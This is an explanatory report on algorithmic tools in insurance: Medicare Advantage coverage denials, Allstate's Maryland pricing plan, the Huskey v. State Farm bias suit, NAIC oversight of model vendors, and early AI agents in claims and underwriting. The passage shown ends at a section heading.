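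Suppose a tool suggests ending coverage for 100 patients, and 13 of the suggestions are wrong. If reviewers resist wrong advice as often as the very experienced radiologists did, they catch about six of the errors, and seven patients wrongly lose coverage. If they resist it as often as the inexperienced radiologists did, they catch two or three. These numbers are only a rough guide, because reading scans is different from judging nursing care. Insurance reviewers may well do worse, because nobody in either experiment had a manager who wanted them to agree with the computer.

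Targets can distort reviews even when nobody explicitly orders denials. In January 2022, a CVS employee's list of goals for the year included the rate at which staff referred cases to doctors. In reply, the employee's boss tied success in cutting "unnecessary" referrals to how often doctors denied the cases they received. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations thought this could increase the pressure on doctors to deny. That inference seems fair, because the measure makes each approval by a doctor look like an unnecessary referral.

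Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds a case, too little time for automation bias to matter. A reviewer who doesn't open the file signs off without making a medical judgment. The practical remedy is to test reviewers by mixing in cases where the software's suggestion is known to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

### Who noticed, and what monitoring would have caught

In January 2023, two months before STAT first reported on the company's post-acute denials, UnitedHealth staff noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care in an internal email. They were discussing whether machine learning could flag cases likely to be appealed, with the stated aim of making the correct decision early. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspects that the effort was aimed at patients likely to appeal rather than at all wrongful denials. If so, the company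 would have lowered its reversal rate while leaving other patients' denials in place.

A drift test would probably have found no problem with nH Predict, because the tool can influence the outcome it predicts, and its estimates appear more accurate the more closely staff follow them. Suppose a patient needs 22 days of care, the model estimates 16.6 and the insurer stops paying on day 17. If the patient then goes home, the database records a stay of 17 days. The actual-to-expected ratio is 1.02, which suggests an accurate estimate, even though it was more than five days short. If developers later refit the model on such records, they will be training it to predict 17 days for patients who need 22.

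An insurer could partly avoid this by comparing its predictions with stays in traditional Medicare, where prior authorization is rare. It would need to interpret the comparison carefully, because facilities may have their own reasons to keep traditional Medicare patients longer. The insurer could also track how many patients return to hospital soon after their coverage ends.

UnitedHealthcare already had much of a governance file, with a committee, minutes, test results and an AI Review Board. When the 2021 test showed more denials, the committee recorded the explanation that the model was finding evidence reviewers had missed. This may have been true, but to find out, the committee needed independent doctors to recheck a random sample of the additional denials. Nothing in the published minutes suggests that it asked for such a check. Senate investigators used the file three years after the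 test.

PxDx would have passed a drift test even more easily, since a list of codes always produces the same result. Cigna might also have left it out of an inventory of AI systems, though the NAIC bulletin's broad definition would probably cover it. The simplest test would have been to use the time stamps to divide doctors' hours by the number of denials. Anyone could have found the problem this way in an afternoon, without access to the software. Checking a sample of the denials would then have shown how many were wrong, which ProPublica's figures can't show.

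### Laws on automated medical decisions

California responded with SB 1120, which has applied since January 1, 2025. Under the law, only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" and applies to reviews both before and after treatment, so Cigna could not avoid it by arguing that PxDx isn't AI. Insurers must also periodically review their tools' performance and outcomes. But the law doesn't set a minimum time for a doctor's review or require insurers to check a sample of denials, and doctors were already signing PxDx denials.

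Other states followed in 2025. Texas forbids reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Maryland requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes at least every quarter, while under the NAIC bulletin insurers choose how often to do so. Under an Arizona law in force since July 2026, a medical director must personally review each denial based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

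None of these laws would do much for the patients in the nH Predict case, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' health costs themselves.

Since 2024, federal rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) have required Medicare Advantage insurers to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Insurers can refuse a type of post-acute facility only if the patient doesn't meet the criteria for it. In a February 2024 memo, CMS added that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end coverage on that prediction alone. UnitedHealth says it already works this way. To check, an auditor would have to find out what the doctors read before deciding.

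Since January 2026, insurers have also had to give a specific reason for each denial and publish their denial, appeal and reversal rates every year, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. Rates that combine all services would have hidden the increase in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care. CMS is piloting reporting by type of service this year and expects to require it from 2027, though KFF thinks the data will take several years to appear. The inspector general recommended that CMS address the failures behind the reversed skilled nursing denials, but the agency neither agreed nor disagreed.

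CMS has also begun to use such tools itself. Since January 1, 2026, its WISeR model has tested AI and other technology for prior authorization of selected services in traditional Medicare in six states, including Texas and Arizona.

Miranda Yaver, who studies coverage denials, told the journalist Patrick Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal so that regulators could separate bad denials from billing errors and changes in a patient's condition. This would make the published rates much easier to interpret. The explanations would not cover denials that patients never appeal, so CMS would also need to regularly repeat the inspector general's audit on a random sample of denials from each large insurer.

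## Unequal treatment in car and home insurance: Allstate and State Farm

Critics accuse car and home insurers of using models that treat some customers worse than others with the same risk or the same damage. In 2014 Maryland's regulator found that an Allstate pricing plan did this, before any customer in the state had paid under it. In Illinois, two Black homeowners are suing State Farm over claims software that it has allegedly used since at least 2018. Maryland had Allstate's own calculations for each policy, while the homeowners have had to rely mainly on a survey.

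### How Allstate's plan worked

In 2013 Allstate told Maryland that it had a more accurate model of risk, and that nearly all of its 93,000 car insurance customers there were paying outdated prices. Moving straight to the new prices would have changed some premiums by thousands of dollars. Allstate proposed to move premiums towards them gradually, saying it wanted to avoid extreme changes that might drive customers away.

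The Markup (2020), a news outlet that investigates technology, describes the three prices in the filing:

- The current premium was what the customer already paid.
- The indicated premium was what the customer should pay under the new risk model.
- The selected premium was what Allstate proposed to charge.

Allstate used a personal multiplier called Complementary Group Rating to get from the current premium to the selected one. The multipliers ranged from about 0.11 to 9.38 and filled a table of 1,101 pages. Allstate based them partly on "retention models", which estimate how likely a customer is to stay after a price change. These models had dozens of inputs, including the number of vehicles, the age of the youngest driver and the current premium. Setting prices partly by how customers will react to them is called price optimization.

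When Maryland's regulators asked for more information, Allstate gave them the three prices for 92,792 policies. These two drivers, both 42-year-old women in Baltimore County, come from The Markup's accompanying news story.

| Six-month premium | First driver | Second driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current | $3,611 | $1,885 |
| Increase needed to match risk | $1,165 (32%) | $1,167 (62%) |
| Proposed increase | $706 (20%) | $86 (5%) |

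Allstate estimated that both women were underpaying by almost the same amount. The first would have made up 61% of the shortfall at once, and the second only 7%.

Geoffrey Cabin, a Maryland regulator, disapproved the filing in May 2014. He objected that Allstate was not limiting increases in a way that "treats all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally". His objection seems to allow gradual price changes, as long as the same limit applies to customers with similar risks.

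### The 2020 analysis

The Markup and Consumer Reports found the filing in a public database and published their analysis in February 2020. They dropped 70 policies whose zip codes had no census data and sorted the rest by proposed price change.

| Proposed change | Policies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change, or a discount of up to 0.5% | 48,700 | 52.5% |
| Increase of up to about 5% | 42,191 | 45.5% |
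| Increase of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | 2.0% |

A short rule reproduced almost all of these price changes. Customers who were due a discount got almost none of it. Customers who were due an increase got at most about 5%, unless they already paid at least $1,883.97 for six months and were due an increase of at least $381. All but 200 of the customers who met both conditions got the larger increase.

The journalists confirmed the pattern with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a few yes-or-no questions. The tree identified 356 of the 366 large increases among the policies held back for testing. It also put 99.7% of those policies in the right category, but this is weaker evidence because a tree with only one question, whether the customer was owed a discount, would have scored about 98%.

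The term "suckers list" better describes the customers who were owed discounts than those facing large increases, for whom The Markup used it. By Allstate's estimate, the drivers facing 20% increases were paying too little, and in the published examples they would still have paid less than their indicated premium. The customers owed discounts were overpaying by $218 on average and would have received a discount of $2.46. One man, whose indicated premium was $1,795.52, paid $6,149.75 and would have received a discount of $5.83. Customers would have missed out on more than $10.5 million of discounts in the first six months.

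Men, people aged 41 to 62, and people in zip codes where at least 75% of residents were "nonwhite" would have been overrepresented among customers with large increases. Customers aged 63 or over held 19% of all policies but 26% of policies in the discount group.

The racial result is the weakest of these findings. The filing didn't record drivers' race, so the analysis used the racial make-up of each zip code. Because the plan based large increases on the current premium, any group that already paid high prices would be overrepresented among the drivers facing them. The Markup suggests this explanation for middle-aged drivers, and it may hold for the zip codes too. The analysis doesn't show that Black drivers would have paid more than white drivers with the same current and indicated premiums.

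### Allstate's reply and the other states

Allstate responded that its rating plans comply with state law and that the Maryland proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". It called the reporting misleading because the plan was never used. Allstate had received the statistics and the code about three months before publication and raised no specific objection to the statistics.

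Allstate had defended the method in more detail to regulators. One of its lawyers wrote that the multipliers replaced "an ad hoc, judgmental practice" with uniform mathematics. The company also told Georgia regulators that states had already approved every variable in the model, and that its price changes were revenue neutral, meaning increases and decreases balanced out. These defenses don't address Cabin's objection, because a formula can combine lawful variables into an unlawful price, and a plan can be revenue neutral while customers who pay too much subsidize those who pay too little.

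States reached different conclusions about similar plans, according to The Markup.

| State | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Florida | Regulators said they would reject the plan, and Allstate withdrew it |
| Rhode Island, Louisiana | Regulators raised concerns, and Allstate withdrew the plan |
| Georgia | Rejected in 2019 as discriminatory |
| Utah, Colorado | Regulators made Allstate remove the retention models |
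| Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Wisconsin | Plans on file in 2020 mentioned a retention model |

Arkansas was the only one of those last ten states to give a reason. Its spokesman said that state law bans only discrimination based partly on race, colour, creed or national origin. New Mexico had approved a filing without reviewing it and didn't know whether the filing contained a retention model. By 2020, at least 18 other states and Washington, D.C. had publicly prohibited price optimization. Allstate denied that its plan was an example of price optimization, although it had used the term itself in a 2011 filing for investors.

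Regulators also had trouble learning from one another. Maryland's public record lists the filing as "withdrawn", although a state spokesman said Allstate withdrew it only after receiving the denial. In February 2015 Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the plan. Louisiana's chief actuary, Rich Piazza, said insurers don't volunteer such information, adding "we don't even know half the models' names". The model inventory in the NAIC's new questionnaire would help regulators identify the models, but an examiner would still need customer-level prices to see what a model does.

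The Maryland filing proves what Allstate proposed to charge and that a regulator found it discriminatory, but not that anyone was overcharged or that the retention models in other states work the same way. A separate California case concerns prices that customers paid. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (2022) reports that the state's insurance department and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog filed documents alleging that Allstate had overcharged loyal customers by $1 billion.

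### The survey behind Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm in December 2022, and Riian Wynn joined the case in March 2023. Huskey reported hail damage to her home near Chicago in June 2021. She waited nearly four months for a decision, and State Farm then paid only for the interior.

In March 2022, a storm tore the roof covering off Wynn's townhouse and the three attached to it. She and a white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, filed claims on the same day. Wynn alleges that her claim took about three months longer and required more documents, and that State Farm paid for less of the damage. But a difference between two neighbours' claims could have many causes, so the lawsuit depends on the survey.

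In 2021, the polling company YouGov surveyed 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in six Midwestern states. It asked how long their claims took, whether State Farm requested more paperwork, how often they dealt with staff and how their claims ended. New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, which also represents the plaintiffs, analyzed the responses, according to NPR Illinois (2022). The results below come from Huskey and Wynn's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023).

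| Experience | White | Black | Probability of such a gap by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim paid within a month | 39% | 30% | under 5% |
| Asked for more paperwork | 46% | 64% | under 1% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | under 10% |

The gap in paperwork is the most convincing of the three. If the respondents were a random sample and all answered, the true gap is probably between 9 and 27 percentage points. For payment within a month, the gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. In the third comparison, the complaint contrasts "one-to-three" contacts with "three or more", so a customer with exactly three would fit both categories.

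State Farm objected to the response categories and to the possible lack of controls for factors other than race. The second objection is serious. In a hypothetical case, State Farm asks for more paperwork on 80% of roof claims and 30% of other claims, whatever the customer's race. If roofs made up 68% of the Black respondents' claims and 32% of the white respondents', the survey would show the 64% and 46% in the table. Such a large difference in the kind of damage seems unlikely, but only the claim files can rule it out.

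The survey also does not cover software. The plaintiffs allege that State Farm uses tools to sort claims into those the company can pay almost immediately and those that need scrutiny, and that these tools use data correlated with race. They base these allegations on the company's public statements, its vendors' marketing and research on bias in other algorithms.

### What the court has decided

State Farm said publicly that the suit "does not reflect the values we hold". In court it argued that the Fair Housing Act, a federal law against housing discrimination, doesn't cover how insurers handle claims. It also argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states, blocks the suit.

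Judge Virginia Kendall's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of September 2023 dismissed two of the three housing claims. One failed because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged that State Farm's conduct made their homes unavailable to them. The other failed because binding precedent holds that insurance is not "financial assistance". The surviving claim covers discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home, which include home insurance because lenders require it. Kendall also found no conflict with Illinois law, which itself forbids racial discrimination by insurers.

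The surviving claim is for disparate impact, so the plaintiffs have to show a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them, but not that State Farm intended to discriminate. At this stage Kendall had to accept their factual allegations as true and decide only whether the case was plausible. She did not find that the software is biased or that State Farm treated Black customers worse.

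The next dispute was over whether the software exists. In February 2024 Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones. He wrote in his order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether State Farm had any such tools, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". Some of the confusion may have been about definitions, because State Farm wanted to limit the search to machine learning and AI. Still, an insurer with a complete inventory of its models should be able to determine within a day whether it has such tools.

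Harjani left claims data for all affected customers, which could confirm or refute the survey, to a second phase. In January 2025 the court denied most of the plaintiffs' motion to obtain more evidence and granted State Farm a protective order, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). While State Farm's request was pending, the court had paused subpoenas to seven outside companies, including the software vendors Salesforce and Duck Creek.

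As of February 19, 2026, the parties were still gathering evidence, and the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. The legal background may also change. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its rules on disparate impact. Without those rules, courts would have to decide for themselves when such claims can succeed, though the 2015 Supreme Court decision that recognized the claims would still stand.

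### How an accurate model can produce unequal outcomes

Accuracy monitoring compares a model's predictions with what happened later. An insurer can do this thoroughly and still miss a large gap between groups of customers. Finding that gap requires monitoring group outcomes, which means comparing results such as the price customers in each group paid or the time they waited.

Allstate's plan would have been just as unequal if its risk model had predicted claims perfectly in every price band, because the inequality entered after the model had estimated risk. Testing the retention models for accuracy would not have helped either, since the more accurately they predicted who would stay, the better Allstate could identify customers willing to overpay. A useful test would have compared the selected premium with the indicated one. The man with the $5.83 discount would have paid 3.4 times his indicated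 premium, and Allstate had both figures on file.

Claims screening can also go wrong by sending too many of one group's claims to investigators. In this invented example, fraud is equally common in groups A and B, but the software sends investigators twice as many claims from group A as from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 20 | 20 |
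| Investigated | 200 | 100 |
| Fraud found | 10 | 5 |
| Share of investigations that find fraud | 5% | 5% |
| Honest customers investigated | 190 (19%) | 95 (10%) |

As in the earlier example of fraud checks in one neighbourhood, investigations find fraud equally often in both groups, but the software flags more honest customers in one of them. Here the gap can also grow, because the insurer's records now show twice as much fraud in group A, although the true rates are equal. A new model trained on those records would learn to flag that group even more. The plaintiffs quote the Center for Economic Justice: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." An insurer can break this feedback loop by investigating a small random sample of the claims that its software clears.

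### Finding a gap without race data

An insurer can fill in the last row of that table by race only if it knows its customers' race. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that State Farm knows this, because its website lists race among the information it collects. That list is broad, including fingerprints and browsing history, so it doesn't show that the company has race on file for each homeowner with a claim.

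An insurer without such records can't measure a racial gap directly, but it can estimate customers' race from their names and addresses, as Colorado's draft test does with BIFSG, or compare neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood comparisons tend to understate the gap because most areas contain customers from both groups. Random errors in BIFSG also tend to make the gap look smaller.

An insurer can also survey its customers, as the plaintiffs' lawyers did. A survey with 151 Black respondents has only about an even chance of detecting a true nine-point gap. With about 1,600 claimants from each group, an insurer would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. State Farm handles about 24,000 claims of all kinds a day, by the plaintiffs' figures, so it should have enough claimants. It could then match the answers to its files and compare claims with similar damage, which outsiders can't do.

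State regulators could require this comparison or make it themselves in a market conduct examination. In March 2022, nine months before Huskey sued, two consumer groups asked every state insurance commissioner to investigate racial bias in claims handling and report what their departments were doing about it (Consumer Federation of America, *Insurance Departments Need to Investigate Racial Bias in Claims Handling*, 2022). An insurer or examiner that finds a gap may have no duty to publish it. Colorado keeps insurers' reports confidential, and answers to the NAIC's questionnaire are also confidential. Customers are unlikely to learn of a gap from their insurer. The NAIC told The Markup in 2020 that it had never heard of an insurer voluntarily telling customers about discounts the insurer had withheld.

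## Models bought from vendors: the NAIC's proposed oversight framework

Insurers buy many of the models they use, and the homeowners suing State Farm sought evidence from seven outside companies as well. An insurer is legally responsible for how a bought model treats customers, even if the vendor won't reveal how the model works. An NAIC working group has been drafting a framework that would let regulators question vendors directly.

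### Responsible for a model it can't inspect

State insurance departments license insurers but not most vendors of data and models, and the customer's contract is with the insurer. If buying a model shifted responsibility to the vendor, an insurer could avoid the ban on unfair discrimination by outsourcing its pricing. Holding the insurer responsible for a model it buys is sensible, but it works only if the insurer can find out whether the model is sound.

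An insurer often can't inspect a model it buys from a vendor. Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, said in August 2026 that insurers filing rates in his state don't have access to vendors' data sets and model details, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). Vendors have a commercial reason to withhold this information, since a competitor could copy the formula.

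Regulators have also had difficulty getting information from vendors. Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the working group, described a large vendor that didn't provide information his department requested. The department drafted a bulletin telling insurers to stop using the vendor, and the information arrived soon afterwards (NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2025)). Threatening the vendor's sales worked, but it was a slow and drastic way to get the information.

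Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told the group that her members had not reported problems getting information from vendors. She and McKenney could both be right if insurers ask for less than a regulator would.

### What a contract can secure

The NAIC model bulletin encourages insurers to seek the right to audit vendors and the vendors' cooperation with regulators. A careful insurer would also ask for test results and notice of changes.

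| Contract term | What the insurer gains | Likely weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit rights | An expert can inspect the model and the vendor's controls | The audit may cover only information security |
| Test results | Accuracy and bias figures for each version | Averages across all clients can hide errors among this insurer's customers |
| Notice of changes | Time to compare the old and new versions | The vendor may decide which changes count |
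| Cooperation with regulators | The vendor answers an examiner's questions | The vendor may refuse where state law doesn't protect its secrets |

Notice of a model change is probably the most useful of these for monitoring, provided it comes before the change and the vendor keeps both versions running for a while. The insurer can then score the same customers with both versions and examine those whose scores changed most. This test doesn't require the formula, so the vendor can't object that it would expose a trade secret.

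A small insurer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Gyger and Bayerle (2026), in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, a letter for the American Council of Life Insurers, warn that smaller companies have less leverage to get vendors to register with regulators. They presumably have less leverage over contract terms too. But insurers are not always the weaker party. Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute recalled that in a 2003 federal merger inquiry, a claims software vendor argued that it could not harm competition because insurers had too much economic power over it (NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026)). The vendor had an obvious reason to argue this. Bargaining power probably depends on how easily each side could replace the other.

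An insurer with a weak contract can still check for vendor changes by buying scores for the same set of, say, 200 properties every week. If many scores jump at once, the vendor has probably changed something.

### From compulsory registration to a voluntary registry

On December 9, 2025, the working group released NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) for comment. Vendors would have had to register before insurers could use their products in any work that directly affects consumers. They would have described how they build, test, monitor and change their models, and how they report and fix defects. A state could have asked for a particular model, for instance after complaints, and then approved it, with or without conditions, or disapproved it.

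The NAIC group received twenty-three letters in response, many of them opposing compulsory registration. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association wrote that few recent proposals had caused its members as much "urgent and consistent concern". By March 2026 the NAIC group had agreed to start with a registry for pricing and underwriting, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). On July 8 it released a much narrower draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026).

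| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Compulsory before use | Voluntary |
| Insurance covered | All lines | Property and casualty, such as home and car |
| Uses covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Place of registration | Each state or a national database | One registry run by the NAIC |
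| List of insurers that bought the product | No | Yes |
| Yearly attestation by a senior person | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of material changes | To regulators | To the registry |
| If the vendor withholds information | State may bar use of the model | State may bar use of the data or model |

Only the registry is voluntary. If an insurer uses a vendor's model for pricing or underwriting, someone must still file the model with the state. The vendor must also answer the regulator's questions, whether or not it has registered, or risk a ban on its product. Kristin Abbott of the property casualty association doubted that registration would be voluntary in practice, and her doubt seems fair.

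The July draft is weaker on monitoring. In January, Sam Kloese, who reviews models on the NAIC's staff, suggested that vendors document how they check that a model still works on new data (his comments are in the same set as Gyger and Bayerle's letter). The July draft omits this suggestion and the December items on monitoring and defect reports. A registered vendor's governance would still have to be consistent with the model bulletin, which covers monitoring in general terms. But the draft explicitly assigns monitoring only to the insurer, which has less information about the model than the vendor does.

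Eleven more letters had arrived by August, and Lapham hoped to have a final text ready for the NAIC's Fall National Meeting in November. It is unclear whether the group met that goal. Adopting the framework would not by itself give states new powers over vendors. McKenney argued that regulators could run a voluntary registry without new legislation, though the NAIC draft says that some states may need new statutes to keep vendors' information confidential.

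### Trade secrets, bargaining power and direct accountability

Vendors mostly accept that regulators should see their models, but disagree about the terms. ZestyAI, which analyses properties for insurers, supports most of the July draft because vendors could file documents directly with regulators without showing them to insurers. Its representative, Bryan Rehor, opposed filing duties in states that protect vendors' secrets less well than insurers'. The NAIC would share confidential material only with states that can lawfully keep it secret. Both positions are reasonable, but regulators in a state with a strong open-records law might then be unable to see the model used to price residents' policies.

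The complaint about duplicate regulation applied most strongly to the December draft. Insurance Services Office, a data and analytics company owned by Verisk, multiplied the roughly 800 technology firms at one industry conference by 54 jurisdictions and got more than 43,000 registrations. A single registry largely solves that problem. Klarkowski still sees overlap with existing filing rules, and some states already accept models directly from vendors. Nevada and New Hampshire let vendors submit them through the electronic system that insurers use for rate filings. But Nevada's system doesn't accept models used only for claims or fraud detection, which are the uses regulators know least about.

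Vendors also object to the yearly attestation, which would require a senior person to certify that the product complies with insurance law in every state where insurers use it for pricing or underwriting. Rehor correctly pointed out that the vendor doesn't control how an insurer uses a score, and that the same product can be lawful in one rating plan and unlawful in another. The attestation could therefore give false assurance. The vendor could instead attest to things it controls, such as having tested each version before release and told every client about it.

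The Committee of Annuity Insurers asked that companies be able to rely on a regulator's approval of a vendor instead of repeating the checks. That would save work, but a regulator can't tell from paperwork whether the vendor's score suits a particular insurer's customers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association more usefully asked that vendors tell insurers about concerns regulators have raised. The July draft doesn't require this, so an insurer could keep using a score without knowing that a regulator has concerns about it.

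Consumer advocates want vendors to answer to regulators directly. Twenty-five of the NAIC's consumer representatives asked for registration of every vendor that does business with an insurer, regardless of its size or the product's use. They argued that neither the vendor nor the insurer may know all the uses when the insurer buys the product. Eversman asked why registration wasn't mandatory if it benefited both regulators and insurers. She also opposed limiting the framework to pricing and underwriting, because regulators tell consumers who complain about claims payments that they have no mandate to investigate.

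The advocates have the better argument on scope. A short compulsory form listing the vendor's name, products and clients would take little effort to complete, and regulators could require detailed documents only for the models that matter most. General-purpose technology companies might still refuse to sign, as insurers fear, so regulators would need a rule for these companies.

### One risk score at three insurers

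Suppose a vendor's model rates roofs from aerial photographs on a scale of 0 to 100, where a higher score means a worse roof. On the night of June 1, the vendor refits the model to newer photographs. The new version mistakes solar panels for damage and adds 20 points to the scores of the 4% of homes that have them. Three insurers use the score.

| Insurer | Use of the score | What it sees in June |
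| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Sets prices for 100,000 homes | Renewal premiums rise by 0.8% on average |
| B | Refuses renewal above a score of 70, with 5,000 renewals a month | Refusals double from 100 to 200 |
| C | Checks for old damage when the score is above 60, with 40 roof claims a month | One or two unusual disputes |

At insurer A, 20 points add 20% to the premium, or $400 on a typical $2,000 policy. Once every policy has renewed, 4,000 households are overpaying by a total of $1.6 million a year. The overall actual-to-expected ratio falls only from 1.00 to 0.99. Among homes with panels it falls to 0.83, but the insurer doesn't record solar panels, so it has no reason to calculate that figure.

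Insurer B notices within weeks, because its monthly refusals normally vary by only about 10. It pulls 50 refused files and finds panels on about half the roofs. It can stop using the score and offer to renew the policies, but it has no duty to warn its competitors and may not know that they use the same score.

Insurer C has too few claims to see a pattern. Each customer gets a letter blaming part of the damage on wear, and each case looks like an ordinary disagreement about a roof. But repeatedly scoring a fixed list of 200 properties would have revealed the change, since about eight of the scores would have jumped by 20 points overnight.

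The vendor could have found the fault most easily. Before the release, it could have scored 10,000 homes with both versions, without any claims data. About 400 of the scores would have jumped by 20 points, and the vendor could have found out why by looking at the photographs.

Under the July draft, a registered vendor would have to report the update only if it was "material", which the draft doesn't define. Kloese had asked about this kind of update, which uses new data with the same variables and which he calls a "model refresh". He wrote that insurers generally file refreshes with the state, but some vendors are unsure whether they have to. If the vendor did report it, the notice would go to the registry. The draft gives regulators access to the registry but doesn't mention access for insurers, so A and B would still depend on their contracts for a warning. Insurer C might not appear in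 the registry because it uses the score only for claims, though the December draft would have covered all three insurers.

### Many insurers, one supplier

A homeowner refused by insurer B might try insurer A, but A would add a surcharge based on the same mistake. This weakens the protection that competition normally gives customers. Suppose three insurers each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all three refuse about one good applicant in 8,000. If they use the same score and cut-off, all three refuse one in 20. The real difference is smaller because separate models often learn from similar data, but buying the same score removes whatever independence the insurers' errors had.

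Regulation could make this dependence worse. The American InsurTech Council, which represents technology firms and insurers, argued that the December draft's fixed costs would drive out small vendors and leave a few that are "too big to fail". The risk is real, since a large vendor can spread the cost of documentation over many clients. But the market can also concentrate without regulation, and when it does, regulators need to know which insurers depend on which vendors.

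Insurers' dependence on a model also makes it harder to ban. If half the home insurers in a state price with one score, banning it overnight could leave them unable to issue quotes. Rehor asked for written notice, a seriousness threshold and time to fix the problem. A state could agree to these terms for missing paperwork but keep the power to suspend a version that is harming customers. Insurers could prepare by keeping an older rating plan that works without the score.

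Regulators can sometimes see a fault that affects more than one company. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance division described a vendor that gave insurers records of drivers' traffic violations from several states. States differ on which violations an insurer may charge for, and insurers used the data without knowing which ones counted under Nevada law. Some vendors had asked for an exemption for companies that only pass on government records, and Stolyarov gave this case as a reason to refuse.

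No regulator can yet find such faults routinely. Complaints name the insurer, because customers seldom know who supplied the score. The registry's list of buyers would help a state trace a faulty score to other insurers, and the vendor names in the NAIC's examination questionnaire could also help. But the registry would not collect refusals, price changes or complaints, and nobody would have the job of searching it for patterns. Anthony Habayeb of Monitaur, an AI governance company, described the plan as more a repository of information than an active review, and Lapham agreed.

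The group also hasn't decided whether states would see each other's findings. Raymond Guzman of Maryland asked in July, on behalf of his chief actuary, whether one state could read the concerns another had raised about a vendor's filing. Lapham wasn't sure the framework provided for it, according to the NAIC minutes. The group could settle this by adding a registry field where a state records which version of a model it has questioned and why. Without it, up to 50 departments might each have to discover the same faulty score.

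## General-purpose agents in claims and underwriting

Connecticut's December 2026 proposal would require insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions, Rodriguez reported. The second requirement is relevant to agents because, unlike pricing formulas, they act through tools and could, for example, issue a payment without authorization. The EU AI Act already requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, while the NAIC's model bulletin has no explicit equivalent.

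How much the proposal adds will depend on its legal form. The Connecticut Insurance Department set out its current expectations in *Bulletin MC 25*, under which insurers based in the state file a certification every year. If the new duties come in another bulletin, the state will still have to enforce them through older statutes on unfair practices. A regulation could make the lack of a stop mechanism a violation in itself.

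In an interview with Zinnia, an insurance software company, the state's insurance commissioner, Josh Hershman, discussed why the ambiguous word "testing" in the model bulletin "leaves carriers frozen". A duty to keep testing will cause the same trouble unless insurers know how many decisions to check and what error rate is acceptable.

### Early pilots

In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told state regulators that agents were still mostly in early pilots. Most of the deployments he sees are for lower-stakes work, such as research or answering frequent questions, according to the NAIC's minutes. Companies typically tell him that they don't use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. In underwriting, AI usually turns documents into structured data, and in claims it writes summaries for adjusters.

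AM Best has no formal process for collecting this information, so Imsirovic was relying mostly on conversations, and insurers have a reason to sound careful when they talk to the agency that rates them. Later reporting is consistent with his account, though. In November, *Insurance AI's Next Test* (Blosfield, 2026) reported that insurers were "beginning to look toward" agents, citing Chris Newman, who runs the insurance technology company ACORD Solutions Group. Newman added that many US insurers have spent heavily on their existing systems and need to preserve that investment, which probably slows adoption. The pace may still pick up soon. Imsirovic expects the conversation to look different within a year, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), an account of the August session written by a company that sells AI for claims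 letters.

Developers outside insurance are moving faster. Imsirovic cited a study that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, carried out with the Bank of England. It reviewed more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. Most of these do medium-stakes work such as editing a file, but finance had more action tools in high-stakes roles than the researchers would have expected. The number of servers (here, programs that offer tools to agents) able to execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures describe what developers build, and insurers may use little of it, but the tools are readily available to an insurer that wants an agent to pay claims.

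### One question on autonomy

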